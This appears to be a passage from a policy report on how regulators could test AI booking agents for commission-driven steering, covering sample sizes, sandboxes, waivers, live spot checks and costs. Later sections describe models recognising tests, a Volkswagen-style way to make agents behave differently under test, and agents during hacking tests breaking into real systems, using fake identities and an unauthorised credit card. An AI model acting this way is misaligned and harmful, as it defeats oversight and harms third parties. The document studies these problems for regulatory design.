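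The 40% rate without a commission also needs an explanation, because Hotel C is more expensive and no better. The agent may give too little weight to price or too much to the hotel's description. Banning commissions would not correct either fault.

### How many runs are enough?

Smaller effects need much larger tests. Suppose the commission raises Hotel C's share from 50% to 55%. Testers commonly aim for 80% power, meaning that they would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. They also commonly use a 5% significance level, so a test of an agent that ignores commissions would raise a false alarm one time in 20. The number of runs needed in each arm, with and without the commission, is:

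n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

With 400 runs in each arm, the test would detect this effect less than a third of the time. A provider could run a test this small and truthfully report that it found no significant effect, so a rule should require providers to report the confidence interval as well as whether the effect was significant. A regulator who saw "3 points, with an interval from −4 to 10" would know that the test was too small to rule out serious steering.

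More runs are affordable in a simulation. If the agent reads 10,000 tokens per run at $5 per million, the 3,120 runs would cost about $156, plus a smaller amount for the text it writes. By comparison, a five-point shift across 100,000 bookings would cost travellers $150,000.

Repeating one request thousands of times may add little information, because a model may give nearly the same answer each time. Suppose each arm uses 40 different requests, repeated ten times each, and half of the variation in the results comes from differences between the requests. The 400 runs would then provide as much information as about 73 independent ones, and the interval in the example would widen to roughly 4 to 36 points. Using the same requests in both arms removes much of this uncertainty, which is the main reason for pairing them.

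Once a tester has found an effect, they can use further runs to look for the cause. In the invented results below, Hotel C always pays its commission, and the tester changes the system prompt and the order of the hotels separately.

| System prompt | Hotels in random order | Partner hotels first |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about partners | 40% | 45% |
| Instruction to prefer partners | 55% | 60% |

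Here the instruction adds 15 points and the order adds 5. A regulator that made the provider delete the instruction would remove most of the steering, but the effect of the order would remain.

Outsiders cannot remove a commission or read the system prompt, so a realistic test needs the provider's cooperation or a legal power to demand it. An agent may also behave differently in a test than it does with real customers.

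### The EU's regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox could give an authority the access it needs, but the term covers very different arrangements. Brookings' *The AI regulatory toolbox* (2023) describes sandboxes ranging from a simple exchange of documents and feedback to a computing environment that the company and the regulator share. A paired test would be possible in the shared environment, but not through documents alone.

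The EU's AI Act defines its sandboxes as controlled frameworks in which a provider develops and tests an innovative AI system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. The provider and the authority first agree on a plan, which can include testing in real-world conditions. The authority gives advice, writes a report at the end and can stop the testing if it finds serious risks that the provider cannot reduce. The Act does not require the plan to include a paired test, so the authority would have to ask for one.

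According to *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), by the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, authorities cannot fine a provider that follows the sandbox plan in good faith, but the provider remains liable for any harm it causes. It receives no tax relief or similar incentive. Raposo expects sandboxes to struggle to attract participants, because companies would be volunteering for close scrutiny in return for little more than guidance.

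Voluntary entry also limits what a sandbox can show about commercial steering. A provider that knows commissions influence its agent has the least reason to apply, so good results from participants would be weak evidence about the rest of the market.

The schemes have also been slow to start. According to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026), which cites the European Parliament's research service, only Spain had a working AI sandbox in August 2025, and 16 countries had announced no plans for one. Spain's sandbox had hosted 12 high-risk systems, a category that would not normally include a hotel-booking agent. The EU has moved the deadline for each member state to have a sandbox running from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027 (Lynx Legal, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

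The same reform created an EU-level sandbox under the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI. Smaller companies get priority access, which could help a travel start-up, but the agents with the most users come from larger companies such as Google, OpenAI and Amazon.

### Singapore and the United Kingdom

Singapore's programme comes closest to a technical test. In early 2025, the country's AI Verify Foundation and its media and technology regulator started a pilot that matched companies using generative AI with specialist testing firms. That July they turned the pilot into a continuing scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which also covers agents. The scheme helps companies decide what to test and how, but it doesn't exempt them from the law.

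The scheme's stated concerns include data leaks and prompt injection, in which hidden text tricks an agent into following someone else's instructions. Testers could use much the same tools to examine the effect of commissions. But participation is voluntary and the provider helps decide what testers examine, so it could leave its commissions out.

Several British regulators run their own schemes. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first well-known regulatory sandbox for financial technology in 2016. The FCA can give a firm limited permission to trade, relax some of its rules or promise not to take enforcement action over an agreed test. In 2025 it added AI Live Testing, which advises firms on assessing and monitoring AI that they are ready to use with real customers. The first group included tools that help people decide how to spend and save, which could raise conflicts of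 interest like those in the hotel example.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, advises participants in its own sandbox but does not exempt them from the law. It publishes a report when a project ends. Brookings considers these reports particularly valuable because other companies can learn from them how to comply. A report on a booking agent could describe how the provider kept commissions from influencing the agent's choices and which tests it used to check this.

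In October 2025 the British government proposed "AI Growth Labs", in which regulators could temporarily suspend or change particular rules for supervised trials.

### Schemes in US states

Some American states already offer companies relief from state laws. A 2024 law lets Utah sign agreements that reduce a company's penalties or give it time to correct violations. An agreement lasts up to a year, can be extended once, and can limit how many people use the product. The first agreement concerned a mental health chatbot for teenagers.

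Texas opened a broader programme in January 2026. Participants can test an AI system for up to three years, during which the state cannot punish them for breaking laws the programme waives. They must send quarterly reports on the system's performance, how they are reducing risks, and user feedback. A regulator would learn about commercial steering from these reports only if the participant measured it.

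In July 2025, Delaware directed its AI Commission to help develop a sandbox specifically for agentic AI. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and the state presented the plan partly as a way to attract more.

| Scheme | What a firm gets | What the regulator can examine | Does it cover agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU national sandboxes | Advice, a final report and protection from fines | Whatever the agreed plan covers | Yes, but few schemes are running |
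| Singapore | A match with a specialist tester | Results of tests the firm agreed to | Yes, explicitly |
| UK, FCA | Advice, limited permission or relief from some FCA rules | The agreed trial | Financial services only |
| UK, Information Commissioner | Advice and a published report | Use of personal data | Yes, where they use personal data |
| Utah | Lower penalties or time to correct violations | The terms of the agreement | Yes, though not specifically |
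| Texas | Up to three years without penalties under waived laws | Quarterly reports from the firm | Yes, though not specifically |

None of these schemes makes a test of commissions a standard condition of entry.

### The dispute over waivers in Congress

The main federal proposals would go further than most of these schemes in setting rules aside. The Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act would let banks, brokers and other regulated financial firms apply to run "AI test projects". Each firm would list the rules it wants an agency to waive or change and propose an "alternative compliance strategy". The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill in June 2026, and senators put a similar section into the Digital Market Clarity Act in July. Both versions could apply to an agent that chooses loans, investments or savings accounts, but neither would cover hotel bookings.

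The House bill has sponsors from both parties. French Hill, the Republican who introduced it, argues that firms need room to experiment and that regulators would learn from the results instead of applying outdated rules to new technology. Supporters can point to old rules that fit badly, such as those that assume a person will read a notice on a screen.

Some evidence also suggests that sandboxes help new firms. In a 2020 study of the FCA's scheme, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found that companies raised about 15% more capital after they entered. This measures investors' confidence and doesn't show whether customers got better products.

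Woodall (2026) argues against the bills in *Sandbox or Quicksand*, written for Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. Under the bills, an agency would have to approve a project if it was "more likely than not" to meet their requirements. The agency could then enforce the rules covered by the project only through the strategy the firm had proposed. Woodall objects that this would let companies choose their own regulation, and that it would be especially risky for AI systems, which can change after approval.

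Suppose a bank's agent moves customers' savings into the account that pays the bank the most. The bank asks to be excused from a rule on conflicts of interest and offers to send the agency a monthly summary of complaints instead. If the agency approves, the bank complies by sending the summary. Few customers would complain, because few would know a better account existed.

Woodall also criticises the bills for requiring no continuing tests or audits. Firms would not have to tell customers that they were part of an AI project or let them opt out. The bills give agencies some protection against failures, including emergency court orders and the option of attaching "any other limitations or conditions" to an approval, but Woodall considers both too weak. A determined agency might use such conditions to demand a paired test, but the bills would not require it to.

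Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would extend regulatory waivers beyond finance. Companies could ask the White House's science office to arrange two-year waivers of federal regulations, renewable for up to ten years in total. A provider of AI booking agents could conceivably apply for a waiver of disclosure rules.

Part of this dispute concerns tests that need no waiver. An experiment with invented hotels and no real money harms no consumers, so consumer law gives a firm little reason to seek a waiver before running it. Waivers matter when the firm wants to try its product on real customers. Even then, the firm can measure the effect of a commission without hiding the commission from them.

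An earlier American case shows that regulatory relief can come with useful tests. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told Upstart, an AI lending platform, that it did not intend to take action against it under certain credit discrimination rules. In return, Upstart agreed to compare its model with a more traditional one and share the results. In 2019 it reported that its model approved 27% more applicants, at average interest rates 16% lower. In 2022 Upstart asked to end the arrangement so that it could change its model without waiting for the Bureau's review. Companies that update their agents every few months would probably find such reviews even more frustrating.

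### Relief from rules and the power to probe

A scheme can reduce what a regulator can punish by granting relief from rules, increase what it can find out by granting a power to probe, or do both, as the Upstart arrangement did. The House bill offers a great deal of relief and requires little probing. An audit offers no relief, and the company usually cannot refuse it.

Brookings points out that a regulator can audit a company without trusting its claims, and gives the Australian investigation of Trivago as an example. With a sandbox, a regulator can get the same evidence more cheaply if the company cooperates, and can find a problem before the product goes on sale. But a company that has misled its customers is unlikely to volunteer the evidence.

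In the United States, the FTC can issue civil investigative demands, which compel a company to hand over documents and answer questions. The FTC could probably use them to obtain an agent's system prompt and a list of commissions. It is less clear whether it could make a company run a new experiment.

*Digital omnibus on AI*, by the law firm CMS, describes wider powers in the European Commission's original proposal to reform the AI Act. Under that proposal, the AI Office could request documents, inspect datasets and oversee real-world testing for the systems it supervises. These powers serve to enforce the AI Act, which imposes few duties on ordinary shopping agents.

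Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gives the Competition and Markets Authority a power that fits the paired test almost exactly. The authority can require the largest technology companies to perform a specified test or vary their usual conduct. The power covers only companies that the authority has designated as having strategic market status, or is investigating for possible designation. In October 2025, the authority designated Google's general search service, including AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant. It could therefore probably order Google to compare AI Mode's results with and without a particular commercial arrangement, but it could not use this power against a small travel company with a booking agent.

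Probing also takes skilled staff. Brookings notes that intensive audits need data scientists and a secure computing environment, and that the longer a company's system stays on government computers, the greater the risk to its intellectual property. A regulator could reduce both problems by making the provider run the paired test on its own computers. The regulator would choose the requests, keep them secret until the day of the test and receive the result of every run, so the provider could not prepare the agent for them or report only favourable results.

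## Why might sandbox results not hold outside?

A regulator can keep its test requests secret from the provider, but the agent may still detect that the hotels in the test are invented. Its choices may also depend on features of the real market that the test leaves out, and the provider can change the agent after it passes. Testers can reduce these problems by replaying real requests and checking the live service, but outside testers often lack the access to do this, and regulators may lack the staff.

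### Agents that recognise a test

Models that reason in writing sometimes state that a situation looks like a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found such statements in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's responses at very high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. The older GPT-5.5 made them in 27.7% of responses at very high effort. Because of these rates and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that GPT-6 Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in the tests was not substantial evidence about how it would behave elsewhere.

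A model can also recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of a system card that Anthropic published in April 2026, reports that researchers found signs of test recognition in the model's internal activity in about 29% of transcripts. The model mentioned a possible test in only 1.1% of its turns. In another 6.5%, its internal activity suggested recognition that it didn't put into words. Methods for reading internal activity make mistakes, but someone who read only the text would probably have missed most cases.

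These tests often used unusual situations, such as an opportunity to falsify research data, while a request for a hotel room looks more ordinary. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra redo 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had previously given to AI agents. In 9.6% of them, the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. The rate was 0.76% in the original work, but several models did that work, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

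Recognising a test may make a model behave worse as well as better. When Anthropic (2026) recreated some hacking tests in a simulation, its newest models took severely harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were fake. A booking agent that recognises a sandbox might likewise give less weight to price because no real traveller is paying. Or it might choose more carefully because someone is watching, which would hide any steering.

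Suppose a commission raises Hotel C's share of real bookings by 20 percentage points, but the agent ignores commissions whenever it recognises a test. The test would then measure:

Measured effect = 20 × (1 − share of runs in which the agent recognises the test)

The test would measure a 10-point effect if the agent recognises half the runs as tests, but only a 2-point effect if it recognises 90% of them, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 400 runs in each arm.

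The best remedy is to replay real requests, as OpenAI did with the coding tasks. It kept each conversation up to the last request and had the new model continue from there, while another model simulated the replies from software tools. A third model then compared the original and simulated versions to identify the real one. It mistook GPT-6 Astra's simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

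A provider could do the same with past hotel requests. If its decision logs contain the original search results, it could run each request with and without the commission. It would need to get the users' permission or remove their personal details.

The tester should also check whether the result changes when they exclude runs in which the agent mentioned a test. OpenAI did this when it compared GPT-6 Astra with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour across all the tasks, and about 57% fewer without the tasks in which either model mentioned a test. This is reassuring, but the check cannot exclude cases in which a model recognised the test without mentioning it.

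### What Volkswagen's emissions tests show

A provider could also deliberately build an agent that behaves differently in tests. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars. Its software used signals such as speed and steering wheel position to detect a laboratory emissions test, then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen installed the software in about 11 million vehicles worldwide.

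Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official laboratory emissions tests for years. By 2014, researchers at West Virginia University had driven some of the cars with measuring equipment on board and found that they polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had cheated on the tests.

An AI provider could cheat in a similar way with a few lines of code. The software could omit the instruction to favour partners from the system prompt whenever a request came from a regulator's account or the search returned a hotel that didn't exist. A provider that didn't intend to deceive anyone could also produce an agent that does well only in the test, if it kept adjusting the agent to suit a known set of requests.

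The European Union responded to the gap between laboratory and road emissions by adding road tests, which began to apply to new car models in 2017. The equivalent for a booking agent is to send ordinary requests to the live service from accounts that the provider cannot identify as test accounts.

### What a mock market leaves out

Even an agent that treats a test as real may choose differently in a sandbox than it would outside, because a simulated booking platform usually has fixed prices, users with no history and hotels that never respond.

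Personal data matters because some models in the flight experiments steered richer customers towards sponsors much more often than poorer ones. A new test account would give the agent few clues about wealth, so the tester could miss this difference. The tester can instead give each invented traveller a plausible history of trips and purchases, and run the same requests with several travellers.

Live prices create a different problem, because hotels may change them between the requests run with a commission and those run without one. A tester can avoid this by using one saved set of real search results for both. The saved pages would also keep the confusing descriptions and unclear fees that an invented website might omit.

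Sellers' responses are much harder to reproduce in a sandbox. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated a car rental market in which language models played 200 customers, their assistants and six rental companies. Half the customers received an assistant that could book a car and cancel an optional add-on the company had preselected. These customers saved an average of $13.70 a day while the companies' terms stayed fixed. When the companies could change their terms, they raised daily rates and lowered fees, which reduced the saving to $8.70.

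The paired test of the hotel booking implied that a commission cost travellers $600,000 per 100,000 bookings. If a regulator banned the steering and hotels recovered the same share of the savings as these rental companies did, travellers would keep about $380,000 of that. Hotels might respond differently, but a test with fixed prices cannot measure their response.

Sellers can also make an agent less effective. In the same simulation, customers with an assistant cancelled the add-on in time on 97% of rentals. The share fell to 13% when a company accepted cancellations only by phone.

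A more elaborate simulation is not necessarily realistic. Huang and Xiao's simulated customers read the rental terms on 82.5% of days, whereas a study that tracked real shoppers found that only 0.1% to 1% opened a software licence. Even predicting one simulation from another proved unreliable. Before running the full market, the researchers forecast its results with a simpler model built from the same measurements. The model predicted that customers without an assistant would pay $3.60 more a day, but in the full simulation the increase was $0.40, which was not distinguishable from zero.

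A sandbox is therefore more useful for finding out whether a commission affects an agent than for predicting how much a ban would save travellers. To estimate the savings, a provider could remove the commission's influence in a random half of cities and compare what travellers pay over several months. Making the change for whole cities rather than for individual users would give hotels there a reason to respond to it.

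### Agents that change after the test

The model behind an agent can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it launched. The same model can also appear in a new product. OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra system card on 3 September 2026 and added an appendix on 29 September about dots, the always-on agents that run on the model. A test of the model in a chat window would not show how dots behave with their own tools and instructions.

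A new system prompt can change an agent's behaviour even if the model stays the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert falsehoods when the system prompt asked for them. For example, it wrote that the moon landing was faked after reasoning that the claim was false but low-harm. A deployer could similarly pass a sandbox test and then add an instruction to describe partner hotels more favourably.

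A retest can also miss an important change. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one without some training tasks designed to teach the model to respect limits. That version did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it more usable, so Anthropic released it. After Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a test, Anthropic concluded that removing the tasks had been a mistake.

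A rule could require providers to repeat the paired test whenever they change the model, edit an instruction about vendors, connect a new booking platform or sign a new commission contract. The regulator could use digital fingerprints of the system prompt to check whether the provider had reported every edit.

Automatic tests could catch changes that nobody reports. A weekly test with 400 runs in each arm would cost about $40, assuming, as before, 10,000 tokens per run at $5 per million. But at a 5% significance level, an agent that ignored commissions would fail two or three of the 52 tests each year by chance. After a failure, the regulator should therefore run a larger test with new requests before considering a penalty.

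### Spot checks on the live service

Testers can also act as mystery shoppers. They would use ordinary accounts to ask the live agent for hotels, and stop at the approval screen. If the agent books without asking for approval, the testers would need a payment card and rooms with free cancellation.

An outsider cannot switch off the commission in the live service, but a regulator could compare the live agent with the copy it tested in the sandbox. The regulator would send the same requests to both at the same time and let both search the real booking platforms. If the live agent chose Hotel C 60% of the time and the tested copy chose it 40% of the time, about 95 requests to each would give the regulator an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

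The gap would show that the live agent differs from the copy, but not that a commission caused the difference, since the provider might, for example, have installed a new model. It would still give the regulator good grounds to demand the current system prompt and contracts.

Regulators could use incident reports to decide which agents need these checks. Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to require providers to tell the FTC about unauthorised actions, financial damage and serious departures from users' instructions. One of their examples is an agent that books a costly partner hotel. Providers would have little incentive to report their own steering, so regulators would also need complaints from users and vendors.

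### Tests that reached real systems

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents under test had acted against real people or organisations. All the cases involved tests of hacking ability, in which the testers had turned off some of the usual safeguards.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its incident on 21 July. Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported. Anthropic later found a fourth. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a separate case.

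| Tester | Did the tester intend to allow internet access? | What happened | What the organisation concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No, the models found a way out | Models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, to obtain answers to the test | Safety and security must keep pace with capabilities, and tighter controls are worth slower research |
| Anthropic | No, a setup error left the connection open | Four Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems | Proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but the models also reasoned with bias and acted recklessly |
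| AISI | Yes | Agents took 19 unauthorised actions, and one used fake identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project | Testers must justify internet access and monitor agents as they work |

The 19 actions at AISI occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe them as 19 of 122 test cases, but some runs contained several actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. A volunteer who maintained the software project refused the malicious code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. AISI also stressed that no agent had broken out of its sandbox, because the testers had deliberately connected the agents to the internet.

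Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly called the real internet a simulation. It later replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because much of their training takes place in one. A shopping agent that assumes this could spend real money believing it was simulated. During a training exercise, Mythos 5 used a colleague's credit card to buy a ticket without clear authorisation, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. It was right about the sandbox, but a model may not always be able to tell whether it is in one.

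Anthropic considers these behaviours unlikely in ordinary use. A hotel-booking test is also easier to contain than a hacking test. The tester can connect the agent only to the invented platform, provide payment details that work nowhere else and automatically stop any run in which the agent tries to reach another system. AISI advises that containment should not depend on the model obeying its limits.

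Clearer instructions also made a model less likely to attack targets outside the exercise. In a later AISI simulation described in OpenAI's system card, GPT-6 Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not specify whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 runs when they more explicitly ruled it out.

The task must also have an acceptable solution. AISI found that some of its instructions had wrongly led agents to believe they could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. It suspects that nearly impossible tasks encourage rule-breaking. A hotel test should therefore either include a suitable room or let the agent report that none is available.

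Tighter isolation can make a test less realistic, and so easier for the agent to recognise as a test. Saved copies of real booking pages are a good compromise, since the agent sees realistic hotels but cannot book one.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Congress is considering, might not cover accidents like these. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it would require large developers to report certain severe events only when they occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". To cover these accidents, a regulator that requires sandbox tests could also require developers to report any test that reaches a real system.

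### Access and legal risk for outside testers

Outside testers can do the most when a provider cooperates, but then the provider sets the terms. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra and could see the model's written reasoning on two of them. It could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 for comparison. Anthropic gave METR, an AI evaluation group, an initial eight weeks to investigate its four incidents, with access to transcripts and permission for employees to share confidential information. Even AISI, a government body, receives models under voluntary agreements, according to Shepparton News.

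Testing a service without permission can break its terms, which often prohibit false accounts and automated requests, and the company can respond by closing accounts. In 2021, for example, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform.

In the United States, researchers have also worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to create fake profiles to test job websites for discrimination. A federal court decided that merely breaking a website's terms would not be a crime under the Act. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren* (2021), but neither decision prevents a company from suing for breach of contract.

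A tester might also face legal claims from the websites an agent visits. Huang and Xiao note that established companies have sued the makers of AI shopping agents. In 2025, for instance, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped in Amazon's store.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to some company data. In the United States, proposals and policies have focused more on protecting researchers from punishment. The most detailed proposal for AI is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues. They want AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts.

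| Route | Who qualifies | What it provides | Limits for a hotel test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the provider | Testers the provider accepts | Whatever access the two sides agree on | The provider can refuse or allow too little time |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Researchers approved by a national authority | Data from the largest platforms and search engines, for research on systemic risks | Excludes small booking agents and gives no power to switch off a commission |
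| US Justice Department policy, 2022 | Good-faith security researchers | Prosecutors should not bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Does not stop lawsuits or account closures, and steering may not count as a security problem |
| Proposal by Longpre and colleagues | Good-faith AI researchers | Protection from lawsuits and account suspensions | Depends on companies' promises and does not open contracts or system prompts |

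A safe harbour would be enough for mystery shopping, because the tester needs to use only the public service. A paired test also requires access to the provider's records. A law could therefore protect anyone who tests the public service responsibly and let the regulator approve a smaller group to work inside the provider's systems.

Companies have some legitimate reasons to want limits on testing. A hotel could pose as a researcher to learn how to manipulate the agent's ranking, and thousands of automated requests could slow the service. The law could limit the number of requests, prohibit access to other users' data and require testers to report security flaws privately first. Longpre and colleagues also suggest that independent institutions could vet researchers, so that companies could not exclude their critics.

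### What testing would cost a regulator

Reliably detecting a five-point effect takes 3,120 runs, a small number for a large developer. Anthropic runs about 4,100 sessions per model in just one of its safety audits, and OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 tasks for GPT-6 Astra.

The earlier $156 estimate assumed that the agent reads one short page per run. A realistic booking could involve six pages of 10,000 tokens each, and some agents reread everything they have seen whenever they open a new page. The following estimates use the Claude Fable 5 prices in *Behold Mythos!*, $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, and assume that the agent writes 2,000 tokens per run.

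| What the agent reads in each run | Tokens read per run | Cost of 3,120 runs |
|---|---|---|
| One page | 10,000 | $624 |
| Six pages, each once | 60,000 | $2,184 |
| Six pages, rereading earlier pages each time | 210,000 | $6,864 |

Staff would probably cost more than computing. Suppose a regulator tests 50 agents four times a year, and each test takes 80 hours of work at $100 an hour. The 200 tests would take 16,000 hours, or about nine full-time employees, and cost $1.6 million. Even at the highest computing cost in the table, the whole programme would cost about $3 million a year. The FTC's 2024 budget was about $426 million, which also paid for its work on mergers, fraud and privacy.

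These figures cover routine tests but not court cases. Australia's competition regulator sued Trivago in 2018, and the court did not set the penalty until 2022. To bring a similar case against an AI provider, a regulator would need lawyers, expert witnesses and engineers, and the engineers could earn far more at the companies they investigate.

Legislators could cover these costs by charging providers for testing, as many regulators do in other industries. Several agencies could also share one laboratory, since a test environment for hotels needs only modest changes to work for flights or car rentals.

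A regulator with too few staff to test every provider could test a random selection each year, but it would need larger fines to deter steering. In the paired test, the commission caused 20,000 extra bookings at Hotel C out of every 100,000 bookings, worth $540,000 to the provider. If the regulator tested every provider each year and always detected steering, any fine above $540,000 would make steering unprofitable. If it tested only one provider in four, the fine would have to exceed $2.16 million.
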